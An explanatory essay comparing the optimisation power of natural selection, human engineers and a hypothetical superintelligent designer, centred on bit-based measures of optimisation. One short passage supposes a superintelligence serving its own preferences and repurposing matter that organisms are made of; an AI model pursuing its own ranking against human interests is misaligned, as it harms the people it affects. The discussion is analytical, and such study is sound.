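# Comparing the optimisation power of natural selection, human designers and a superintelligent designer

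## What is being compared

For thousands of years, people who wanted to travel quickly over land rode horses, because nobody could build anything better. Then engineers built cars, trucks and tractors. American farms held more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3 million in 1959, according to the USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*. Much of that fall had to do with ploughing rather than travel. Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* describes an almost complete switch from animal to mechanical power in American agriculture. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* put the number of horses in the United States at 6.65 million in 2023, but that figure includes horses kept off farms, so it is not directly comparable with the older counts. Americans now use horses mostly for sport, recreation or therapy, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's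 *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024).

Natural selection produced the horse, which breeders later altered, and human designers produced the car. Writers on artificial intelligence and philosophers of biology have asked whether the power of these two processes can be measured on one scale, and which has done more. They have also asked whether a designer far more capable than any human could make things that serve a rider, or anyone else, better than existing organisms do.

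Natural selection and designers are both usually called *optimisation processes*, meaning processes that reliably produce outcomes ranking high on some preference ordering, whether or not they have minds. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better, and may be held by an agent or implicit in a process. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, on Read the Sequences, introduces the idea with a car whose parts somebody jumbles at random. Hardly any jumble would carry a passenger, so for someone who wants to travel, the car is an extremely improbable object. *Optimisation power* is the size of that improbability, usually given in bits.

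The improbability is measured against a random draw. Creationists argue that atoms shaken in a box would never form a rabbit, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, agrees that they would not. The argument fails against evolution because rabbits came from a process that kept useful accidents and built on them for a few billion years.

### Natural selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the standard statement of natural selection, published by the biologist Richard Lewontin in 1970. Individuals in a population differ in body and behaviour, and different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. Parents and offspring tend to have similar rates, so the difference carries over to the next generation. In Darwin's example, a wolf with longer legs catches more prey, starves less often and leaves more long-legged cubs.

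A simple model shows the arithmetic. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, *A* and *a*, with shares *p* and *q* of the population's copies. Let $w_D$, $w_H$ and $w_R$ stand for the reproductive success of animals with two, one and no copies of *A*. The share of *A* in the next generation is then

$$p' = \frac{w_D p^2 + w_H pq}{w_D p^2 + 2 w_H pq + w_R q^2}$$

Suppose *A* starts at a frequency of 10%, and one copy raises an animal's reproductive success by a tenth and two copies by a fifth. After one generation, the frequency of *A* is about 10.9%. This change is small, but the same process repeats in every later generation until nearly every animal carries *A*.

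Many rounds of natural selection, each starting from the result of the last, can turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye. This is *cumulative optimisation*, in which lasting improvements build on earlier ones. In natural selection, the genome stores these improvements.

### What selection prefers

Natural selection "prefers" *A* only in the sense that *A* becomes more common in the equation above. Selection has no desires, and its preference ordering ranks variants by how well they get themselves copied. Yudkowsky argues that describing selection as having preferences is justified only if the description predicts something. A person who plays chess against a strong computer can predict that the computer will win without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, a biologist who knows that selection ranks wolves by their descendants can expect wolves to have legs good for hunting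 without observing any hunts. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment that any behaviour could count as optimising something if there were no limit on the preferences one may ascribe. Yudkowsky replied that ascribing a preference counts only if it makes some outcomes more surprising than others before they occur.

Even so, the description is an approximation, as Read the Sequences concedes for both humans and evolution. Gene variants can outcompete each other in a cycle, with *A* beating *B*, *B* beating *C* and *C* beating *A*, and a population going through that cycle is not optimising anything. In the model above, if animals with one copy of each version do best, the population settles at a mixture of the two. Some genes spread by getting into more than their usual share of sperm or eggs, without benefiting the animal that carries them.

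Biologists disagree about how much this matters. Birch observes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that population geneticists distrust the idea of selection as a maximiser, while many other biologists still hold that organisms behave as if maximising their fitness. The philosopher Samir Okasha's chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* is closer to the geneticists' view. It argues that selection pushes a population uphill on the adaptive landscape only under particular conditions, and then not usually by the steepest route, so comparing selection to goal-directed choice is misleading. That is a good reason not to treat selection as a slow engineer. But it is compatible with the weaker claim that selection has reliably produced bodies very good at surviving and reproducing, and a comparison of optimising power needs only that claim.

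A wild horse that throws off anything that lands on its back may rank high in natural selection's ordering but at the bottom of a rider's, which depends on comfort, speed, temper and the cost of feed. Breeding brings the two orderings closer together, because people decide which animals reproduce. CNRS's *Animal domestication* reports a 2025 study of 262 genetic variants, which found that one very rare mutation, near a gene called *GSDMC*, suddenly became common as people domesticated horses. In mice, changes to the gene produced a flatter spine and better coordination, and the researchers infer that the mutation made horses easier to ride. The review *Integrative Advances in Equine Genomics* dates the start of intense selection near the gene to about 4,750 years ago and the mutation's high frequency to about 4,150 years ago, so the change took about 600 years.

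The archaeology is in dispute. Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026) argue in *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding* that people managed, milked and rode horses long before 2200 BCE, and that domestication was a drawn-out process rather than a genetic breakthrough. On either dating, breeders chose among variants that mutation supplied rather than planning a flatter spine. The horse is therefore an organism that human preferences have shaped, not an *artefact*, which is a thing an agent makes to a design.

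### Human design

A human designer can model something before building it. An engineer can reject a bridge design on paper, or accept a change that makes a machine run worse for now because a later part will make it run better. Natural selection can do neither, because it acts only on variants that already exist and on how they reproduce now. *Search versus Design* describes human design as alternating between building something and dividing it into parts, which produces an explanation of what each part does. Another engineer can then change a car's brakes without rethinking the engine.

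Design also involves trial and error and some selection. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as two nested loops. A fast inner process, such as a firm's planning, learns efficiently but may be wrong. A slow and wasteful outer process, such as bankruptcy, removes the firms whose plans failed. So design differs from natural selection partly in how much it relies on trial and error and selection, as well as in kind.

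Culture made human design cumulative. A cat learns all its life, but what it learns is lost when it dies. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* likewise argues that learning within a lifetime was in effect lost at each death until people could build on their predecessors' progress. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither could work out how to build the other's structure. Humans make an enormous range of things and pass on the skill through speech and writing. "Human designers" therefore refers to much more than individual people. Yudkowsky tells a commenter that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science to build.

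### A superintelligent designer

A *superintelligence* is an agent far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work, including design. Some companies are trying to build one. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a book review in The Argument, describes their aim, in the book's words, as AI that is smarter than humans at everything.

A superintelligent designer might differ from human engineers in more than speed. Read the Sequences points out that genes rarely change how selection itself works (sex is a rare exception), and that human inventors have not changed the structure of the human brain. Both processes have improved their products while barely changing themselves. An AI able to rewrite its own code could also improve the process it uses to design things. The essay calls this reasoning by analogy, which it says is good at best for qualitative predictions, and any claim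 about what a superintelligent designer could make is a forecast.

### Total, rate and cost

"Which is the more powerful optimiser?" can mean at least three things, which an invented example about bread helps to distinguish. In a village, each household copies its neighbours' loaves, with accidental changes, and people copy the better loaves more often. Over 300 years, the villagers bake 3 million loaves and end up with 60 lasting improvements. A baker with a notebook then spends a year on 240 test loaves and finds 12 more. A food company starts from the same village loaf, runs its ovens day and night, and finds 24 in a year with 24,000 test loaves. In this example, all the improvements are equal in size.

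| | Total improvements | Improvements per year | Loaves per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 60 | 0.2 | 50,000 |
| Baker | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Company | 24 | 24 | 1,000 |

The village has accumulated the most, the company is fastest, and the baker wastes the least flour, so which is best overall depends on which of these measures matters.

Writers on selection and design often switch between total, rate and resource use without saying so. Read the Sequences compares rates when it contrasts the millions of years that selection needs for a complex new design with the single afternoon in which a programmer can design a machine of a hundred interdependent parts. Yudkowsky's essay covers all three measures in a couple of sentences. It says that people cannot yet build a butterfly (total), that engineers use vastly less time and material than a planet's worth of evolving species (resource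 use), and that they are "catching up fast" (rate). Yudkowsky defines intelligence as *efficient* optimisation, power divided by the resources spent, and on that definition calls evolution stupid by human standards. Somebody who thinks selection is far ahead on the total can accept this, because it is a judgement about resource use.

Tim Tyler, another commenter on the essay, noted that if one ignores time, resources and the number of trials, the best method is usually to try every possibility. A bakery could find the perfect loaf by baking every conceivable recipe, but doing so would bankrupt it.

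The total is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. The baker's finished loaf contains 72 improvements, but 60 of them came from the village. Similarly, engineers work with brains that selection produced, so how much of a car to credit to selection depends partly on how one chooses to count. Discussing the chess computer Deep Blue, Yudkowsky advises comparing like with like. He compares Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, the champion it played, and compares Deep Blue's programmers, perhaps together with the economy behind them, with natural selection. By the same rule, one compares a horse with a car, and selection with engineering.

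The butterfly is also an uncertain guide to the total amount of optimisation. In *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, Malmesbury (2025) starts from the same fact, that people can build reactors and microchips but no insect that flies, feeds and lays eggs, and explains it by how little information a butterfly's genome contains. Malmesbury argues that human engineers routinely make more complex things but cannot make anything so compact. Several commenters reject the essay's measure of complexity, but we clearly cannot tell how much optimisation went into a thing from failure to copy it alone.

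### Better for whom

Whether a car improves on a horse depends on whose preference ordering one uses. A car carries five people at motorway speed without tiring, but it cannot graze, heal or reproduce. With a superintelligent designer, there are two quite different orderings one could use.

In one version of the question, the designer serves human preferences, so people judge the result. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* describes artificial horses that are easier and more fun to ride, cheaper to own, and more loving. They would compete on the qualities for which people kept horses after the car. Some owners might still reject them for sentimental reasons, because they want a living horse born of other horses, and no copy can satisfy that wish.

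In the other version, the designer serves its own preferences, not those of riders. This is the case behind the same page's argument that an AI could find uses for matter and energy that it ranks above the organisms now made of them. As Yudkowsky stresses, great power to reach high-ranking outcomes does not determine the ranking, so a designer might be able to build the ideal riding horse but not want one.

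Both versions assume that designs better than existing organisms are physically possible and that the designer could find them. They differ on everything that follows, so establishing this premise about capability is not enough to show that anyone would be better off or that any organism would disappear.

### Where the views part

One view is that natural selection has out-optimised human designers, because billions of years of accumulated improvements have put more optimisation into organisms than people have so far put into machines. Another is that human design is more powerful, because it gets results in years or days with few trials, and its machines already move faster and lift more than any animal. A third is that no single scale fits both, because natural selection tunes a body for many demands at once, while human designers build to a stated purpose.

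People who hold these views disagree about how much natural selection could have accumulated with the time and populations it had, and about how machines compare with organisms that do the same job. They also disagree about how much a better designer could improve on existing organisms, and about whether a better artefact would replace the organism once somebody had made it.

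## Measuring optimisation power in bits

Comparing natural selection and engineering on one scale requires a unit, and the usual candidate is the bit. Yudkowsky proposed the measure in September 2008 and described it at greater length the following month in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

### The formula

The calculation needs a list of possible outcomes, a preference ordering over them, and the outcome that the optimiser achieved. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the achieved one, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes minus the logarithm to base 2. If $x$ is the achieved outcome, $N$ is the number of possible outcomes and $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ is at least as good as $x$, then

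$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y : y \succeq x\}|}{N}$$

Suppose an engineer can build any one of 1,000 bicycles, prefers faster ones, and builds the tenth fastest. Ten of the 1,000, including the one built, are at least that fast, so the share is 1 in 100 and the score is $\log_2(100)$, or about 6.6 bits. The fastest bicycle would score $\log_2(1000)$, or about 10 bits, which is the maximum for a choice among 1,000 outcomes. The slowest would score zero.

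Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion outcome about 40. Most feats of design are far rarer than that, so the measure uses a logarithm. In Yudkowsky's example, a Toyota Corolla contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms and scores very high without being optimal, since some possible cars are faster, safer and more economical.

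These bits are related to physical entropy but are not the same thing. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world survives. Somebody forces it to the safe position. By the second law of thermodynamics, this must release a bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. The universe as a whole is no more orderly, but the world has moved one bit up the preference ordering because nobody cares about the photon.

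### The same formula in biology

Biologists reached the same formula by asking how much information a molecule needs in order to do a job. Jack Szostak, who studies the origin of life, introduced *functional information* in 2003, and Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, applied it to text and computer programs as well as molecules. For a function $x$ and a level of performance $E_x$,

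$$I(E_x) = -\log_2 F(E_x)$$

where $F(E_x)$ is the share of all possible configurations that perform at least that well. Performance at the chosen function takes the place of the preference ordering.

Hazen and colleagues' simplest example is a ten-letter message that has to bring the fire brigade to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. There are $26^{10}$ strings of ten letters, about 141 trillion. They guess that about 1,000 of these, such as FIREONMAIN, would get a quick response. That is one string in 141 billion, or about 37 bits (they give 36). Many more strings, such as DANGERFIRE, would work less reliably, so lowering the required level of performance lowers the score.

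For real molecules, the fraction that work has to be measured. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made about 6 trillion proteins, each a random chain of 80 amino acids. They attached each protein to the messenger RNA that encoded it, so they could read the sequence of any that worked. Then they selected the proteins that stuck to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They ended up with four ATP-binding proteins, unrelated to one another or to any protein then in the databases.

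Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, reports an estimate that about one random chain in $10^{11}$ has a given biological activity. This gives ATP binding a score of $\log_2(10^{11})$, or about 37 bits. There are $20^{80}$ possible chains of 80 amino acids, so the maximum score, for a function that only one chain could perform, is about 346 bits.

The estimate is rough. Brem points out that the RNA attached to the early proteins seems to have helped them bind, so proteins on their own may succeed less often than one in $10^{11}$. Dividing the library by the four proteins recovered would give one in 1.5 trillion, or about 40 bits. A fifteenfold change in the estimated frequency moves the score by only four bits, so even a crude experiment can give a usable figure. The estimate also applies only to the standard of binding that the first rounds of selection required.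 The researchers found the best binder later, after mutating the survivors and selecting again, and proteins that bind as tightly are presumably rarer.

An exact calculation would require knowing how well every possible configuration performs. Sampling can provide an estimate, but only if successful configurations are not too rare. Hazen and colleagues drew 10 million random programs in Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. About one in 1,000 could carry out some logical or arithmetic operation, which is 10 bits. A sample of 10 million will usually miss anything much rarer than one in 10 million, or 23 bits. Keefe and Szostak's far larger library could reach about 42 bits. Nobody can sample random arrangements of $10^{29}$ atoms to find what fraction are cars, and Yudkowsky accepts that exact measurement is impossible outside small, formal domains.

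### Choosing the baseline

The bicycle example assumes that all 1,000 designs are equally likely without the engineer. Suppose instead that the workshop usually copies its competitors, and that without the engineer it would build one of the ten fastest bicycles half the time. The engineer's bicycle is just as fast as before, but because the workshop now has a ½ probability of matching that standard without the engineer, the score falls from 6.6 bits to 1.

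The score also depends on which outcomes one includes and how one divides them up. Suppose the ten fastest bicycles come in 100 colours each and the other 990 only in black. Counting each colour as a separate outcome makes 1,000 good outcomes out of 1,990, so the score is about 1 bit. If one ignores colour and adds 9,000 slow designs that no workshop could build to the original 1,000, the score rises to about 10 bits.

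| Baseline for the same bicycle | Share at least as good | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 designs, all equally likely | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| Same designs, with half the probability on the ten fastest | 50% | 1.0 bit |
| Ten fastest counted once for each of 100 colours | 50.3% | 1.0 bit |
| 9,000 slow, unbuildable designs added to the list | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |

Extra detail doesn't change the measurement if it multiplies the numbers of good and bad outcomes by the same factor. In the fire example, the string FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST would bring the fire brigade whatever letters followed it. Adding a letter to the end multiplies both the number of strings that begin this way and the total number of strings by 26, so the proportion stays the same.

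With continuous quantities, no way of counting the possibilities is obviously right. Suppose a wheel can be up to a metre across, larger wheels are better, and the engineer makes one of 90 centimetres. If all diameters are equally likely, 10% of the possible wheels are at least as large, and the score is 3.3 bits. If all areas are equally likely, 19% are at least as large, and the score is 2.4 bits.

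The usual repair replaces counting with a *default distribution* $p$, which assigns each outcome its probability in the optimiser's absence. MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a survey of proposed measures, write the result as

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outcomes. If $p$ is uniform, this is the original formula. Painting a bicycle in 100 colours now divides its probability among the colours without changing the total, and unbuildable designs get no probability at all. The score has a plain meaning too, since 2 bits means that the default had a one-in-four chance of doing at least this well.

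This solves the counting problem, but somebody still has to choose $p$. A commenter on the survey argues that working out the default distribution is nearly the whole problem. A measure of optimisation ought to reflect that getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but the formula does so only if $p$ already includes that difference. Another commenter worried that optimisation would vanish as the observer learned more, since somebody who knew exactly how the engineer worked would not find the bicycle surprising. The reply was that $p$ describes what one would expect without an optimiser, so knowing about the engineer should not change it. That answers the worry, but it requires a clear idea of what the world would be like if only the optimiser were removed.

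The right baseline for natural selection is far from clear. One could remove only the differences in reproductive success, leaving animals to breed and mutate as before. The baseline would then start from viable animals, most of whose offspring are also viable. Or one could draw genomes entirely at random, in which case nearly all of them would be nonfunctional. A horse would score far more bits against random genomes than against the unselected offspring of its parents.

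People also use baselines without noticing. *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests that a solution obvious to a human seems likely to turn up anyway, so people give it little credit, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. The essay offers this as one reason people said in 2008 that AI had made no progress. They were comparing machines with an ordinary person rather than with a random draw, and by that standard the machines scored below zero.

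### Rare is not the same as good

Even with an agreed baseline, the formula uses only the ranking of outcomes. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong objected that the formula measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He wrote that nobody would need to fear an AI whose solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only very slightly better.

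Some of those who replied thought this was a virtue. They argued that if a much rarer solution is hardly any better, it is because the problem leaves little room for improvement. One described a task where solutions are worth between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

The reply is correct about where the small gain comes from, but it supports Armstrong's point. We can only tell how much the extra bits improved the solution by comparing the solutions' values, which the bit count leaves out.

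Biologists have measured how rarity relates to quality in at least one case. Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, compared eleven kinds of RNA molecule that bind GTP, a relative of ATP. They found that binding ten times as tightly takes about 10 more bits, meaning that such molecules are about a thousand times rarer. If the trend continued, 20 more bits would make the binding a hundred times as tight.

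The number of bits needed for a given improvement differs between problems and can change within a single problem. In the Avida experiments, Hazen and colleagues plotted how often random programs carried out a given operation against how rare it was for a program to reach that count. The curve had sudden steps. They suggest that the programs fall into separate families, each with its own maximum, so a slightly better program can belong to a much rarer family.

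Armstrong's description also needs a qualification. A high score means that a solution is hard to find by random guessing, but other methods may find it at once. A commenter compared two puzzles. The first is to find the number that you add to $x$ to get $z$. The second is to set true-or-false variables so that a long logical formula is true. If a random guess has the same chance of solving either puzzle, say one in a million, then solving either scores about 20 bits. But a pocket calculator solves the first by subtraction, while no known method is guaranteed to solve large puzzles of the second kind quickly.

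A later comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguishes *effort*, the resources a search uses, from *power*, which the bit count measures and which one can observe from the results alone.

### Scores based on utilities

To answer Armstrong, a measure has to take account of how much better one outcome is than another. A *utility function* $u$ does this by giving each outcome a number. As with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. If $u$ represents someone's preferences, so does $2u + 5$, and a good measure should give the same answer for both.

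The difference between ranks and utilities matters most when results are uncertain. MacDermott and colleagues extend the rank-based score to an uncertain action by averaging it over the action's possible outcomes. Suppose the default gives equal chances of winning £0, £80 and £100, and the player values every pound equally. One action secures £80 for certain and scores $\log_2(3/2)$, or about 0.6 bits. Another gives an even chance of £0 or £100 and has an average score of about 0.8 bits. The second action scores higher, even though its average winnings are £50, compared with £80 for the first.

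The survey tries to bring utilities in by asking what share of the default's expected utility, measured upwards from the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Writing $u_w$ for the utility of the worst outcome,

$$OP_u(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)\,(u(y) - u_w)}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,(u(y) - u_w)}$$

Changing the zero or the unit of $u$ doesn't affect this score. Unfortunately, the formula gives low scores to outcomes that are far better than the alternatives and high scores to outcomes that are only slightly better than most of them, which is the opposite of what Armstrong wanted. Take the 1,000 equally likely bicycles again, and suppose that the ten fastest are worth 1 each and the rest are worth 0. The top ten hold all the value, so the share is 1 and building one of them scores zero bits. If instead the slowest is worth 0 and the other 989 are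 worth 0.99 each, building one of the top ten scores 6.6 bits, although it is hardly better than building almost any of the others.

MacDermott and colleagues instead reject the formula because it depends too much on the worst outcome. Adding an imaginary disaster to the list, with zero probability and a hugely negative utility, would change the score, even though an event that cannot happen should not affect the measure. As the disaster gets worse, the other outcomes all count about equally, and the score approaches the ordinary rank-based one. In the first bicycle case, it rises from zero towards 6.6 bits, so they are mistaken in describing the effect as making the score arbitrarily low.

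John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, took another route, which the survey also covers. One can turn any utility function over a finite set of outcomes into a probability distribution that favours the better ones:

$$q_u(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}$$

Suppose an action $a$ leads to outcomes with probabilities $p_a$. The cross-entropy $H(p_a, q_u)$ is the average number of bits needed to describe those outcomes in a code designed for $q_u$. Substituting the definition of $q_u$ gives

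$$-H(p_a, q_u) = \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] + C$$

where $C$ is the same for every action. So an action that shortens the description by one bit raises expected utility by exactly one unit. The result is elegant, but the bits are now just units of utility under another name. If a firm's utility is its profit, then changing from pounds to pence multiplies every difference in bits by a hundred. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the search for a satisfactory measure goes on.

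One can also give up bits and report how far an action raises expected utility above the default, as a fraction of the gap between two agreed reference outcomes:

$$G(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[u]}{u(x_1) - u(x_0)}$$

If $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the slowest and fastest bicycles, building one of the top ten scores 0.99 when the rest are worthless and about 0.01 when nearly all the rest are almost as good. This is what Armstrong asked for. But $G$ is ordinary expected utility with a fixed zero and unit, and it doesn't measure how rare the result was. Reporting both how rare and how good a result is therefore takes two numbers.

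### Power as a parameter

A more recent definition starts from the optimiser rather than from the outcome. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study what happens when an agent optimises a value function that differs somewhat from the human one. They define an optimiser as a map $\Omega$ that takes a power $k \geq 0$, a value function $g$ and an initial distribution $p$, and returns a new distribution $\Omega_k(g,p)$ over outcomes. It must satisfy four conditions:

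1. With $k = 0$, the distribution stays as it was.
2. Raising $k$ never lowers the expected value of $g$.
3. As $k$ grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any value below the highest possible one approaches 1.
4. As $k$ grows without limit, the expected value of $g$ approaches the highest possible value.

The last two conditions are equivalent when the values of $g$ are bounded. Without the third condition, an optimiser for an unbounded $g$ could leave nearly all the probability on worthless outcomes and keep the average rising by putting a tiny probability on better and better ones.

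Their main example is the *Boltzmann optimiser*, which for a finite set of outcomes gives

$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

Suppose again that the ten fastest of 1,000 equally likely bicycles are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. As power increases, the chance of getting one of the ten rises smoothly, from 1% at $k = 0$ to 2.7% at $k = 1$, 50% at $k = 4.6$ and 99.6% at $k = 10$.

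The definition does not fix a unit for $k$. If the bicycles' values were 0 and 100 instead of 0 and 1, a power of 0.046 would have the same effect as 4.6 did before. Replacing $k$ by $k^2$ would also give a valid optimiser, but the same behaviour would generally correspond to a different value of $k$. In another of Cross and colleagues' examples, the optimiser reaches a best outcome for any $k$ above zero, so powers of 0.001 and a million produce identical results. The definition also does not tie $k$ to time, computation or materials. We therefore cannot tell from $k$ alone whether one optimiser is more powerful than another, let alone twice as powerful. This does not affect the paper's results, which concern the limit of unbounded power.

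For the Boltzmann optimiser, one can convert $k$ into bits by measuring how far the distribution has moved from its starting point. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(\Omega_k \,\|\, p) = \sum_x \Omega_k(x)\,\log_2 \frac{\Omega_k(x)}{p(x)}$$

In the bicycle example, this is 2.3 bits at $k = 4.6$, and it approaches $\log_2(100)$, the 6.6 bits of the original formula, as $k$ grows. The conversion removes the arbitrary unit, but the result still depends on $p$.

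### What a bit count establishes

Once people agree on the set of outcomes, the ordering and the baseline, a score of $b$ bits means that a single random draw would do at least as well with probability $2^{-b}$. Matching the result by drawing at random would therefore take $2^b$ attempts on average. Of two results in the same setting, the one with more bits ranks higher, and each extra bit halves the probability that a random draw would do as well.

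The count also limits how much one can put down to luck. The chance that at least one of $n$ random draws reaches $b$ bits is at most

$$n \times 2^{-b}$$

If a workshop builds 100 bicycles at random and keeps the fastest, it has a 63% chance of getting a design in the top 1%, so a 6.6-bit result would be unremarkable. Keefe and Szostak's 6 trillion proteins were enough to make a 37-bit result likely without any design or gradual improvement. But the chance of finding a 100-bit protein in a library of that size is less than one in $10^{17}$. Anyone who found one could be confident that something other than blind sampling had produced it, provided that the baseline was right.

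The number of bits does not identify what produced the result. It could be a designer with a model of the problem, natural selection building on earlier successes, or ordinary physics. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) applies functional information to sand dunes, which nobody designed, and measures a dune's performance by the smallest disturbance that would break it up. Hazen and colleagues had earlier suggested scoring dunes by how much energy they dissipate. The same dune can therefore have two different scores.

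A high score is not always evidence for an optimiser. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a case in which any optimiser able to affect the outcome would score at least 100 bits. A score of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. To weigh the evidence, one has to compare how likely the actual result is with an optimiser and without one.

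The ordering must also be chosen independently of the result. Otherwise, any sequence of 30 coin tosses would score 30 bits for somebody who decided afterwards that it was the sequence they wanted. The bicycle example meets this requirement because the engineer wanted speed before building anything. The bit counts for a horse and a car cannot be compared directly, because the horse's ordering concerns surviving offspring and the car's concerns passengers.

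## The view that natural selection has out-optimised human designers

Nobody can directly compare the bit counts of a horse and a car. People who think natural selection is far ahead of human designers in total optimisation therefore point to how much testing selection has done and to what organisms can do that machines cannot.

### Time and testing

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin called natural selection "immeasurably superior to man's feeble efforts" at breeding. A breeder has a few decades, while natural selection has had whole geological periods. Breeders choose by what they can see, such as a pigeon's beak, but natural selection also acts on internal organs. Breeders feed long-beaked and short-beaked pigeons the same food, so they never put either beak to its proper use. They also tend to start from a difference large enough to notice, whereas in the wild a tiny difference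 can decide which animal survives.

Engineers have not had much time either. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, which mostly argues the other side, dates the real accumulation of human knowledge to about four hundred years ago. Life has been evolving for some 3.5 billion years, nearly nine million times as long.

Natural selection also tests many mutations in parallel. According to the essay, copying errors occur at a rate of about one in 100 million per letter of DNA per generation. If a species produces a billion young each generation, each with two copies of the genome, any given position in the genome changes about 20 times per generation. Each letter can change to any of three others, so each particular change appears about seven times. A mutation that raises reproductive success by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading each time it appears, so one that goes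 on to spread should appear within two or three generations on average. In a species with only a million young, the wait would be about 2,500 generations. Many insects are as numerous as the first species, but large mammals rarely are.

Natural selection tests each variant in a whole living animal. A bird has to cope with real gusts, parasites and hawks, whereas an engineer's model of a wing leaves out whatever the engineer did not think of. Selection can also favour a variant without anyone understanding why it works. A commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* describes a connection between two small groups of brain cells that makes a malnourished body burn less energy to keep warm. Many similar connections would be useless or harmful, such as one that gave hungry people goosebumps. No breeder would have looked for the useful one, but selection could preserve it because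 its carriers starved less often.

Another commenter adds that testing starts before birth, because sperm and egg cells have to multiply, divide correctly and pass genetic checks. But those tests mostly concern the basic machinery of cells and reveal little about an animal's legs or eyesight.

The number of tests overstates the amount of improvement. Most tests repeat earlier ones, and species cannot copy each other's successes. Yudkowsky notes, for example, that a new snake venom does nothing for foxes. Some improvements cancel out, as when rabbits get better at escaping and foxes get better at catching them. Darwin did not think selection had reached the best possible results. He observed that in every country introduced species had beaten some of the natives, so the natives could have been better adapted.

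The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) describes research on the connections through which genes regulate one another. According to the researchers, selection alters these connections much as training alters those in a neural network, so a population can get better at evolving. The article therefore disputes part of a common reply to the argument from time, which is that engineers keep improving their methods while selection always works the same way. Training helps a neural network with new problems only if they resemble the old ones, and the same presumably holds for a population. Populations should therefore improve most at adapting to familiar kinds of change, such as a climate that alternates between warm and cold.

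### What organisms can do

A mare and a stallion with grass and water can make another horse. The foal grows from a single cell and has to stay alive at every stage of its growth. It heals its own wounds, fights off infections and can eventually have foals. No machine does all of this, and a car has to be built in a factory that needs steel, glass and microchips from other factories.

After Yudkowsky's essay mentioned that people cannot build a butterfly, one commenter asked when anyone had built a self-replicating system of any size. Another suggested that a machine shop with a smelter, and blueprints on iron plates, could probably make all its own parts from natural materials. It would need human technicians, but some insects also need a host to reproduce. This comparison overstates the machine shop's independence, because a parasitic insect takes food and shelter from its host but grows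 its own body, whereas the technicians would have to do nearly all the work of copying the shop.

Comparing the two on self-copying also favours selection, because selection rewards it directly, whereas few drivers have wanted a car that can copy itself. By the same standard, selection could be faulted because no animal has a jet engine. Still, a factory that could copy itself from soil and sunlight would be enormously valuable, so engineers have probably not built one because they do not know how.

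### A short specification

In *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, Malmesbury adds that organisms do all this from very short instructions. Malmesbury measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. A version of Tetris fits in 6.5 kilobytes, so its complexity is at most that. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible letters, which comes to 750 megabytes at most. Much of that may do nothing. Yudkowsky had argued that only about 25 megabytes could be meaningful, but he reported in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* that computer simulations had failed to support this argument. Malmesbury argues that a human is simpler than Microsoft Word by this measure.

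Several commenters thought Word was a poor choice, because nobody wrote it to be short. One recalled that an early version came on about ten floppy disks, which would be roughly 14 megabytes. Programmers who care about size can write much smaller programs. The shooting game *.kkrieger* has varied levels, detailed textures and a full soundtrack, yet takes up less than 100 kilobytes. A commenter guessed that the same game in a modern engine would need at least a gigabyte. Malmesbury conceded that he had underestimated how good people are at simple mechanisms, but said the comparison should be between things that do the same job, such as a real butterfly and a robotic one.

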